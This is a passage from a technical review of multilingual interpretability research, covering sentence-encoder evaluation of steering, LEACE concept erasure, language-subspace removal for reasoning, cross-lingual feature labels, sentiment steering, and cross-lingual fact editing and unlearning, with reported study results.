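| El médico no cree que el tratamiento funcione | The doctor does not believe the treatment works | (10, −1, 0) | 0.98 |

The false version scores higher because the encoder gives more weight to the overall wording than to the word "not". Both outputs are in Spanish and on topic, so fastText would accept both, and a judge asked only about relevance probably would too.

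The vectors are invented, but a real encoder can behave the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their SONAR embeddings had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one sentence raised the cosine to 0.98.

Encoders usually do better than this when there is a correct version for comparison. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) tested five encoders, including LaBSE, on 1,850 English sentences, each with a correct Greek translation and one containing a single error. The best encoder scored the correct translation as more similar to the English in 89.3% of cases. The encoders detected wrong facts and words more reliably than wrong tenses or pronouns. COMETKiwi, a model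 trained to judge translations, got 94.5% right overall, but did worse than the encoders on numbers and was weak on dates.

Michail and colleagues ran a similar test in more than 275 languages. They negated a statement, swapped who did what to whom, or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general one. Negation was the easiest change to detect. LaBSE was among the best encoders, but no encoder was perfect. Accuracy also dropped with length. In one of their collections, it was 15.4% lower on paragraphs with one changed sentence than on single sentences. This matters for steering because answers are often a paragraph or longer.

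These tests are also easier than judging a steered answer, because the encoder only has to score a right version above a wrong one. A steered answer gets a single score, and 0.8 could mean a free translation or a close one that gets a number wrong. The size of a drop in similarity is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. In *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025), replacing a single word changed LaBSE's similarity by about the same amount whatever kind of word it was.

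When embeddings come from a language model without further training, the language of the sentences also affects their similarity score. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences in 18 languages with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the same language. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence scored as more similar than the translation. With such a measure, an answer that fails to switch language could score higher than a correct translation.

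Questions with short, checkable answers would avoid most of these problems. For example, researchers could ask a model how many of the three Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the Moon, and a program could check for the word "two" in whatever language the model answers in. If the model gets such questions right when asked to answer in Spanish but wrong when steered into Spanish, the steering has damaged the content. If it gets them wrong both ways, the problem is more likely its knowledge or its Spanish.

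## Can language be removed from hidden states without loss?

Unlike steering, which replaces one language with another, erasure tries to remove all information about language from hidden states, so that later layers could not distinguish a Hindi sentence from its English translation. A method can fail by leaving traces of the language or by removing content along with it.

### What linear erasure guarantees

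A linear classifier gives each hidden state a score, and its average score over a group of texts equals its score for the group's mean. If every language has the same mean, the average score is the same for every language, and a linear classifier trained to recognize the language can do no better than one that ignores the hidden state. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove this in *LEACE* for every convex training loss, including the one used in logistic regression. They also prove that if the means differ, some linear classifier does better. A method that erases language linearly must therefore make the language means equal, and doing so is enough.

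Many edits do that, including setting every hidden state to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a hidden state and μ is the mean hidden state over all texts. W whitens the space, P projects onto the directions along which the languages' whitened means differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

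The whitening matters when the language and content directions overlap. In the example with language along u = (1, 0) and content along v = (0.6, 0.8), suppose a text has content strength 3 and a language strength of 1 in Hindi and −1 in English. Its hidden states are (2.8, 2.4) and (0.8, 2.4). Projecting out u moves both to (0, 2.4), which again gives a content reading of 1.92 along v. If language and content are uncorrelated in the data, LEACE moves both to (1.8, 2.4), which gives the correct reading of 3. LEACE uses the variation in hidden states to calculate how much of the first coordinate comes from content, and keeps that part. The loss predicted by the cosine rule therefore comes from plain projection, and erasure with whitening can sometimes avoid it.

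Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing gender from the vectors that BERT, an older model, computes for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guessing at the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. It rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, so erasure had not removed everything that produced the bias.

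Removing language can cause very little loss. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to text embeddings and used them to find translations in 28 collections of sentences. More than half of the scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, none fell by more than 0.01, and one rose from 0.283 to 0.500. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) erased language from models that match images with text. Language classification accuracy fell from at least 99% to chance, while the models' accuracy at finding the right text changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, about as much as removing a random subspace of the same size changed it. However, these systems only compare texts or images and don't have to generate text in a particular language.

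The guarantee covers only the kind of data used to fit the edit. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) fitted LEACE to hidden states from 12 languages. Classification accuracy dropped clearly for those 12 but stayed at almost 100% for six others, including Dutch and Ukrainian, even though the fit included the related languages English and Russian. LEACE had removed the differences among the 12 fitted languages, but not language information in general.

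### Why a probe finds more than the property it was trained on

Many erasure methods train a probe and project out the direction it uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this direction will usually contain other properties too. Their proof starts from four premises:

1. The hidden state splits cleanly into coordinates for the concept to be removed and coordinates for everything else.
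2. The concept's own coordinates are enough to predict it with 100% accuracy.
3. In the examples that are hardest to classify from those coordinates, the other coordinates also predict the concept.
4. Training finds the linear probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

The probe therefore gives some weight to the other coordinates, even though this doesn't make it more accurate. Tilting the probe slightly moves the hardest examples further from the boundary. It may move other examples closer, but those were further away to begin with. The clean split and the perfect prediction strongly favour the probe, so a real one should perform worse. The fourth premise is roughly true of logistic regression, which approaches the largest-margin probe if training runs long enough on separable data.

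Suppose that a dataset has 100 Hindi texts, of which 90 are news, and 100 English texts, of which 90 are fiction. The first coordinate of each hidden state is for language, positive for Hindi, and the second is for genre, positive for news. The rare combinations happen to show their language more strongly:

| Texts | Count | Original | After projecting out the probe | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
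| Hindi news | 90 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Hindi fiction | 10 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.8, −1.8) |
| English fiction | 90 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| English news | 10 | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1.8, 1.8) |

A probe that reads only the first coordinate identifies every language correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also always correct, but has a larger margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out this second probe's direction moves 180 of the 200 texts to the same point, so Hindi news can no longer be distinguished from English fiction by language or genre. The language of the other 20 texts can still be identified.

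LEACE trains no probe, but the correlation affects it too. The Hindi mean is (1.2, 0.8) and the English mean is (−1.2, −0.8), so making them equal also reduces the difference in genre. For the 180 typical texts, the gap between news and fiction on the genre coordinate shrinks from 2 to 0.4. The guarantee is also narrow, since guessing "Hindi" whenever the second coordinate of the result is positive gives the right answer for 180 texts. Training would not find this rule, because the 20 exceptions lie nine times as far out and exactly cancel the benefit in the training loss.

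With 50 texts in each group, LEACE would leave the genre coordinate unchanged and make the two languages coincide. The probe would still tilt, because its margin depends on where the texts lie, not on how many there are. Translated texts therefore protect a method based on means better than one based on probes. Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, which for language would be translations.

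Their experiments started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained a probe to detect the concept, projected out its direction, and repeated this many times. Whenever the concept and the task were correlated, accuracy at spotting contradictions eventually fell to chance. Stopping when accuracy began to drop did not solve the problem. By then, on artificial text where the concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time, adding or removing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%. The projection had mixed the concept into features that the classifier used.

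A drop in performance after erasure is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the erased property. Nor does a probe that still works afterwards prove that the erasure failed. In the example, setting the first coordinate to zero would remove language perfectly, but a probe could still identify the right language for 180 texts from genre alone. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, conclude that a method should not have to remove all information about a concept, because it would then have to delete whatever is correlated with the concept. They instead calculate how much information each part of the hidden state would hold if the concept's part varied independently of the rest. By this measure, LEACE found a single direction that held much of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural, and removing it left most other information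 in place.

### Does removing language improve reasoning?

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, propose that language interferes with a model's reasoning, so removing some of it should improve the model's answers. They computed each language's mean at every layer from the last token of each problem, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and machine translations of them. Every language had the same problems, so content was balanced as the example requires.

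They then subtracted what the means have in common and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the remainders differ most. Eleven means can differ along at most ten directions. With these directions as the columns of a matrix M, each of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − kMMᵀh

At k = 1, this projects out all the directions. A smaller positive k removes only part of the component along them, and a negative k enlarges it. Zhao and colleagues used values from 0 to 0.4 in the middle layers and from −0.4 to 0 in the late layers, only on prompt tokens. They strengthened the language component in the late layers because removing it there made models answer in the wrong language.

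They tested ten models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. The average rose in all ten, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. These are five of them:

| Model | Correct, unedited | Correct, edited | Right language, unedited | Right language, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.36% | 58.51% | 90.33% | 91.20% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.82% | 70.76% | 79.75% | 84.44% |
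| Qwen-3-4B | 79.56% | 80.04% | 27.30% | 27.31% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.69% | 48.19% | 84.44% | 84.44% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31% | 84.62% | 56.44% | 60.47% |

After the edit, Qwen-2.5-7B answered about 26 more of the 2,750 questions correctly. Its Swahili score rose from 16.8% to 20.0%, Thai stayed at 79.2%, and Bengali fell from 67.6% to 64.4%. Zhao and colleagues point out that some low-resource scores doubled, but in R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B the Swahili score doubled from 8 correct answers to 16. Gains were often larger on other tests. On XWinograd, where the model chooses between two ways of filling a gap, the Qwen-2.5-7B average rose from 68.13% to 74.00%. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the edit did nearly as well on MGSM as reinforcement learning on translated problems, with 59.02% against 60.33%.

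The unedited model scored 55.78% in that last comparison and 56.36% in the main results, so scores for the same model can differ by more than the whole gain in Qwen-3-4B.

The way Zhao and colleagues chose k is a bigger problem. They searched a grid of settings "to find the best results" and don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose k. Suppose an edit has no real benefit but changes whether the model solves 20 of the 250 problems in a language, with gains and losses equally likely. The total solved would typically change by four or five problems. The best of ten independent such edits would still show an average gain of about seven problems, or nearly 3 points. Improvements in all ten models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although selection probably doesn't explain the largest gains, such as those on XWinograd.

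### Language, or distance from English?

Zhao and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B before and after the edit. Those for other languages moved towards English, while those for English hardly moved. Even Chinese moved, although Qwen models train on a great deal of it. As k rose, models increasingly answered in English, whatever the language of the question. In QwQ-32B, the share of answers to Thai problems that were written in Thai fell from 0.9 to below 0.4, while accuracy on those problems rose by more than 10 points.

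If the edit removed language evenly, the languages should have met somewhere between their starting points. They would meet at English instead if, for example, the English mean were (0, 0, 20), the Hindi mean (6, 0, 20) and the Chinese mean (0, 6, 20). These means differ only in the first two coordinates, and setting those to zero moves Hindi and Chinese to (0, 0, 20), where English already was. English has no language component to lose in such a model, because the model represents every other language as an offset from English. If the English mean were (−4, −4, 20), the same edit would move all three languages to (0, 0, 20), where none of them started. The plots look more like the first case, so the edit may be removing distance from English.

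The drift in the answers is weaker evidence for this than the plots are. Qian and Scherrer's experiments suggested that the model defaults to English. If so, it would answer in English after losing any information about the target language, wherever its hidden states ended up.

English accuracy on XWinograd rose from 73.0% to 78.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model whose English states hardly moved in the plots. This would not be expected if the benefit came only from moving hidden states closer to English. The gain may be only ten questions, since the scores are all multiples of half a point, but the average gain over all five languages was not much larger. *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) pushed hidden states away from English while Qwen2.5-7B read the question, and performance improved in every language tested. Since edits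 in opposite directions both helped, we can't infer much about why an edit works from a gain in accuracy.

A more direct test would be to move the hidden states for a Thai problem towards the average of the other non-English languages, by the same distance as the original edit. Accuracy should rise about as much as before if the original gain came from removing Thai features, but not if it came from moving closer to English.

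### Better answers, or answers in another language?

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined what Zhao and colleagues' edit removes and how it affects answers. They built the subspace from the same kind of translated problems, removed it completely from the hidden states for MGSM, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in four models, at every layer and for every subspace size tested. Probes trained before the edit were only 24% to 36% accurate on the edited states in three of the models, at the layers chosen for closer study. The edit had disturbed the features those older probes used, but other features still identified the language.

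This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE. Removing all ten directions makes the language means equal on the problems used to find them, but not on MGSM. At the layer where the subspace fitted worst, it accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared difference between an MGSM problem's hidden states in two languages. Punglia and colleagues also used the directions along which hidden states varied most, found without language labels, and these did slightly better in two of the four models. The "language subspace" may therefore consist partly of the model's most prominent directions in general.

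To judge the answers, they counted one as a success only if it was correct *and* in the language of the problem, which they call joint accuracy. They tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, varying how they built the subspace, its size, and how strongly they edited it:

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the reference strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
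| One direction, reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Of the 37 edited versions, the one with the most correct answers did so badly on language that its joint accuracy was almost 9 points below the unedited model's. Only three versions improved joint accuracy. The best of these, which edits a single direction, gained 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues acknowledge that they chose and evaluated it on the same problems.

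Some of the gain in correct answers could also come from the 512-token limit, which cut off 78.8% of the unedited Telugu answers before the end. Telugu usually takes more tokens than English, so an answer that switches to English is more likely to reach its conclusion within the limit.

These results do not overturn the averages that Zhao and colleagues report, in which the share of answers in the right language mostly held steady or rose. Punglia and colleagues applied each setting to every language, while the code that Zhao and colleagues released picks the best setting for each language separately, giving accuracy twice the weight of answering in the right language, though this version may not have produced the published numbers. But separate averages for correctness and language cannot show whether the additional correct answers were in the right language.

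Changing the prompt produced similar gains in accuracy without changing the hidden states directly. Punglia and colleagues left each problem in its own language but put the worked examples before it and the answer cue in English or Chinese. Across nine languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English and 3.42 points with Chinese, and most answers switched to the language of the examples. The larger gain with Chinese suggests that the method helps by using a language the model handles well, whether or not that language is English.

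The model can work from English examples and still answer in the user's language. When Punglia and colleagues also told GLM-Z1, another of the four models, to answer in the language of the problem, 97% of its answers were in that language. But this didn't reliably raise joint accuracy, the share of answers that met both conditions, which rose from 70.44% to 72.49% in one run and fell from 73.78% to 72.04% in another.

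Neither group reports how accuracy changes when they remove directions that have nothing to do with language. Belrose and colleagues ran a similar control when they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte both before the edit and after erasing random directions, but 1.73 after LEACE. An older method that also makes the means equal raised the error to 3.24, so the cruder edit added at least as much error as the erasure itself.

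Removing random directions would be too weak a control for removing language. In Qwen2.5-7B, 100 random directions accounted for under 3% of the difference between translations, and removing ten would barely change a hidden state. A fairer control would remove directions along which hidden states vary widely for reasons other than language, and would change the states by the same amount as the language edit does.

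## Does a feature or an edit found in one language work in another?

Researchers usually find a feature or make an edit using text in one language, most often English. If the middle layers hold meaning in a form shared by all languages, a feature for a topic should also respond to that topic in Serbian, and a fact changed in English should also change in Hindi. In practice, features and edits often carry over only partly, and changes to single facts carry over less well than changes to general behaviours such as a positive tone.

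### Do feature labels hold in other languages?

A dictionary of SAE features is too large to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "musical instruments". In the larger of the two Serbian studies, Karne also tested whether these labels still hold when the same sentence appears in another language or script. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features that covers four layers of Gemma-3-27B.

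To find features that respond to content, Karne chose those that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which differ in language, script and wording. Another language model then discarded about a third of the labels because they did not purely describe content. For each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence, and counted a miss if it was not:

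| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the same features were inactive 77–96% of the time, so they do depend on a sentence's meaning. But one feature labelled "musical instruments" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about when to push and pull a bow, and inactive on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

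The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the features were selected. Every feature had already responded to an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so it was less likely to fail to respond in those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between these languages and Serbian as an upper bound. The gap between the two Serbian columns doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to select features. Meaning can't explain that gap either, since the two versions differ only in script.

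All the features responded to a Russian sentence, so insensitivity to Cyrillic letters doesn't explain the misses either. The misses seem to come from the combination of Serbian words and Cyrillic script, which is rare in training text. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and most Serbian text is in Latin script. The miss rates rise in the same order.

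The gap between the scripts grows from almost zero at layer 16 to nine percentage points at layer 53, and it also grows with depth in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models. Karne suggests that later layers specialize in the forms of text that the model has seen most often. This would also explain why the features became more reliable on English paraphrases in later layers, but Karne did not test the explanation.

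Feature labels can mislead someone auditing a model because they don't show where a feature stops working. A feature labelled "deception" could detect deceptive statements well in English but miss many of the same statements in Serbian. An auditor would have to test the feature on translations and, even better, use labels based on examples from several languages.

But a miss does not prove that the model failed to recognize the content. Karne notes that a more general feature may be active instead, such as one for music rather than musical instruments. The test also covered only the last token, so the feature could have been active earlier in the sentence. And when Karne checked 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label did not describe,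 so the label was already wrong in those languages.

### Steering sentiment with English words

Steering can carry over to other languages even when individual features do not. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters in 11 languages in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (November 2026). Their vector was the mean difference between very positive and very negative words. One version used only English words, and the other used words from all 11 languages.

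They did not add the whole vector. A classifier selected the few coordinates of the hidden state that best distinguished positive from negative words, which they call neurons, and they changed only those. For each language, the models continued 1,000 neutral sentences, once with positive and once with negative steering. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 judged that it had the intended sentiment and a separate program identified the right language. Each cell gives the success rate with the English vector, then with the multilingual one:

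| Languages | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2% / 87.0% | 41.8% / 40.7% | 43.8% / 42.8% |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3% / 71.8% | 20.9% / 23.4% | 25.1% / 26.5% |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3% / 41.3% | 5.6% / 5.9% | 7.2% / 6.6% |

In Gemma, the English vector worked almost as well in German (90.7%) as in English (95.0%). The multilingual vector did better in the middle group in all three models, but in the low-resource group only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant.

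Some of the failures in the last group come from text in the wrong language rather than the wrong sentiment. When Laurent and colleagues steered Gemma in Sundanese with the English vector, 56.8% of its continuations had the right sentiment, but only 50.3% were in Sundanese, and just 25.6% met both conditions. They did not try a vector built only from Sundanese words, so we can't tell how much better it would have worked.

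The two vectors used largely different neurons. In one middle layer of each model, the overlap between the selected sets was at most 0.34. Laurent and colleagues conclude that the vectors steer distinct internal pathways. Yet before the selection, the vectors for different languages were nearly parallel, with cosines of at least 0.91. Neither figure shows whether the model has one direction for sentiment. The overlap could be low because many coordinates may carry the same information, so a slightly different word list could lead the classifier to pick different ones. The cosines mostly describe coordinates that the steering didn't change, because the selected coordinates account for only about 1% of the squared length or less, judging by the lengths of the vectors.

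An experiment with Gemma in Hausa is more direct, because it changes the length of the vector, the choice of neurons and the direction one at a time:

| Direction | Length and strength | Layers and neurons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 54.6% |
| English | Multilingual | English | 56.1% |
| English | Multilingual | Multilingual | 56.5% |
| Multilingual | Multilingual | Multilingual | 58.9% |

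Switching to the other set of neurons added only 0.4 points, while changing the direction added 2.4. The multilingual direction's advantage was statistically significant for sentiment alone, but not for the success rate.

A vector's length matters more when steering is strong. At higher strengths, the English vector often made the models write gibberish in other languages, but the multilingual vector did so less often. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to vector length. In Gemma, the difference between positive and negative words has a length of about 2,000 in Javanese, while even the multilingual vector has a length of about 5,000. A strength that suits English can therefore push a Javanese hidden state much too far.

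Steering also works from languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took directions for figures of speech such as metaphor and irony from one language and applied them in another. On average, the rate of the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The average rate rose for 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language, although some languages worked better as sources and others as targets.

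### Changing a fact in one language

To edit a fact, researchers change a model's weights rather than its hidden states at one moment. A common approach treats the feed-forward block as a memory. As the model reads the name of a person or place, the block computes a vector called a key. It multiplies the key by a matrix to get a value, which it adds to the residual stream. The editing method finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces that value.

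Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English and tested the edits in four other languages. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Edits to Llama 3.1 8B with a method called AlphaEdit were 97.0% successful in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

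The German result clearly shows transfer. The other three are harder to interpret, because a model that has barely learned the original fact in Urdu might rank the new answer above the original one about half the time without any edit.

To explain the failures, Verma and colleagues compare what an English edit does to the value in another language with what an edit in that language would have done. Let r₁ be the change that the English edit makes for the English key, k₁. For the key of the same subject in another language, k₂, ROME, a method that edits one fact at a time, makes the change αr₁, where

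α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

and C describes how keys vary over ordinary text. If α is 1, the edit has its full effect on the other key, and if α is 0, it has none. An edit in the other language would have made a different change, r₂. Splitting r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part perpendicular to it gives

|r₂ − αr₁|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + p²

Here γr₁ is the part of r₂ that lies along r₁, and p is the length of the perpendicular part relative to the length of r₁. Suppose α = 0.2, γ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The English edit then makes less than half of the change needed along its own direction and none in the perpendicular direction. The remaining error is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95.

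In Llama, p was about 0.9 for German, Hindi and Urdu, and slightly higher for Chinese. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each fact lowered p only to about 0.8. *CLM-Bench* (2026) also found that the edits for one fact in two languages are nearly perpendicular. Editing a fact in both languages at once gave almost exactly the sum of the two separate edits.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the perpendicular part, p, is the main obstacle. It may limit transfer to every language, but it can't explain why German does so much better than Hindi or Urdu, since p is about the same for all three. Differences in α fit this pattern better, since α is 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and less than 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu. A large p also doesn't prove that an edit will fail, because different changes to a value can lead to the same answer.

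They then trained the model to give translations more similar internal vectors, which should raise α. The table shows the results for ROME. ROME's success rates are a rough guide at best, because before this training its edits succeeded only 50.8% of the time even in English.

| Language | α before | α after | γ after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
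| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 33.6% | 39.5% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 46.7% | 59.2% |

Verma and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that aligning the keys is not enough while p stays large. Their formula suggests another reason. The error is smallest when α equals γ, but the training pushed α so far past γ in all four languages that it ended up further from γ than before. Success still rose in Chinese and Urdu, so the formula predicts the model's final answers poorly. Across facts and layers, the size of the error correlated at only 0.11 to 0.22 with how much worse an edit made in English worked than one made in the test language. The training also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

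More encouragingly, *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that facts edited in one language can carry over to languages not included in the edits. In its example, the researchers teach the model in English that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then ask in Spanish where he worked.

Editing can also show whether two languages share a stored fact or the model learned it separately in each. If it learned the fact separately, it may give the same answer in both languages, but an edit in one leaves the other unchanged. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) used this test and found the most sharing between languages with the same type of script. Models often gave the same answers in lower-resource languages as in languages with other scripts, despite little sharing between them.

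### Forgetting a fact in one language

Unlearning is training a model to stop giving certain information, for example about a private individual. Earlier studies usually trained models to forget facts in English and then tested them in other languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the forgetting in those other languages was typically limited and inconsistent.

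Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the language in which a model learned facts and the language in which it unlearned them. The facts came from 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, so the model could not have known them beforehand. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about all 200 in one language, then trained it in one language to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of them. A separate model judged whether its answers still matched the facts.

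The choice of languages helps to separate script from relatedness. German shares both its script and its language family with English. Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. The table shows how many points the score fell when the researchers asked about the two authors in the language of teaching:

| Taught and tested in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
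|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 86 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 29 | 95 | 16 | 17 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 90 | 6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 77 |

Unlearning worked well within a language but much less well across languages, and its effect across languages depended on the direction. Unlearning in English lowered scores on facts taught in Turkish by 55 points, while unlearning in Turkish lowered scores on facts taught in English by only 16. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Forgetting often carried over between closely related languages and weakened across scripts.

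The Turkish result is surprising because the model scored only 11 to begin with when asked in English about facts it had learned in Turkish. But when Xiang and colleagues asked in English and told the model to reply in Turkish, the score rose by 33 points. The model could evidently retrieve the facts from English questions but had trouble expressing them in English. Training it not to answer the English questions could therefore also affect its Turkish answers.

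Another possible reason is that Turkish and English spell an author's name the same or nearly the same way. A model that learns to say "I don't know" whenever it sees that name would do so in both languages. Russian and Chinese usually write the name in their own scripts, so this behavior would carry over less to them.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that even successful unlearning suppresses facts rather than erasing them. They found that it changed mainly the later layers, and that the model still contained much of the information it no longer output.

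Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, used the same invented authors with Aya Expanse 8B, but taught the model the facts in all ten test languages. Unlearning in one language again mostly affected that language, with some large exceptions. In one comparison, unlearning in Russian cut the probability of correct answers in English to 20% of its original level, while unlearning in English cut the probability of correct answers in Russian to 38%.

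Part of this transfer may be damage to the model rather than forgetting. The model also assigned lower probability to facts it was supposed to keep, and the drop followed a similar pattern across languages. After unlearning in French, it answered one French question by repeating pieces of the author's name. Xiang and colleagues report only very small changes to the facts their model was supposed to keep, so their results are better evidence of how forgetting transfers.

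Farashah and colleagues also tried to remove national stereotypes but got a very different result. They trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" when asked, for example, which nationality a wealthy person has. It then chose stereotyped answers less often in all ten languages.

This may be because the model can learn a single habit that applies to every such question, while forgetting two authors depends on recognizing their names. Without a safeguard during training, the model also chose neutral answers to unrelated questions, which suggests it had learned a general habit. The comparison is not exact, because the stereotype experiment used different data, a milder form of training and multiple-choice questions. But sentiment steering also changes a general tendency, and it carries over to other languages better than most edits to facts.

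### Script, relatedness or amount of training data?

For facts, shared script is the best predictor in Xiang and colleagues' results. These are the average falls for their 20 combinations of two different languages:

| | Same language family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Same script | 29 points | 27 points |
| Different scripts | 11 points | 4 points |

Whether two languages were related made little difference to transfer when they shared a script and a modest difference when they did not. But all the same-script pairs come from English, German and Turkish, and transfer was strongest from English, so five languages are too few to settle the question. The table also can't be used to separate the effect of the script itself from the effect of names being spelled the same way.

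Farashah and colleagues instead emphasize grammar. In their experiments, similarity in syntax predicted transfer better than similarity in sound systems, but the correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 explain at most 16% of the variation in transfer. They did not include script as a predictor, and languages with similar grammar often share a script.

The editing results of Verma and colleagues could reflect a shared script or close relatedness, since German and English have both in common. Distant relatedness seems to contribute little. Hindi and Urdu belong to the same broad family as English, but edits carried over to them about as rarely as to Chinese.

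The amount of training data predicts transfer between languages less well for facts. Qwen models are trained on a lot of Chinese, but unlearning in Chinese affected other languages less than unlearning in German did. Oji and colleagues found that frequent mentions in English were necessary for a fact to carry over to Persian, but not sufficient. More data in a language may make facts easier to unlearn in that language. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), unlearning in Qwen2.5 generally worked better in high-resource languages.

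For steering, the amount of data in a language seems to matter more than its script. Steering Gemma with the English vector succeeded in 80.2% of cases in Japanese but only 25.6% in Sundanese, although Sundanese is usually written in Latin letters. Indonesian, which is related to Sundanese and also uses Latin letters, reached 82.3%. Much of this difference probably comes from how well the model writes each language. A sentiment vector does not depend on recognizing a particular name, which may be why a change of script affects it less.

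To make a model forget a fact in many languages, developers can also train it on several of them at once. *μ²-Bench* compared general unlearning methods with LingTea, a method designed for multilingual use. LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the training languages and in 72 of 84 on languages left out of training.

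## Can side effects be predicted or reduced?

Most of the edits described so far changed something besides their target. Researchers want to predict an edit's side effects and to build models in which those effects are smaller. Both goals require a measure of how isolated an edit is.

### How do researchers measure an isolated edit?

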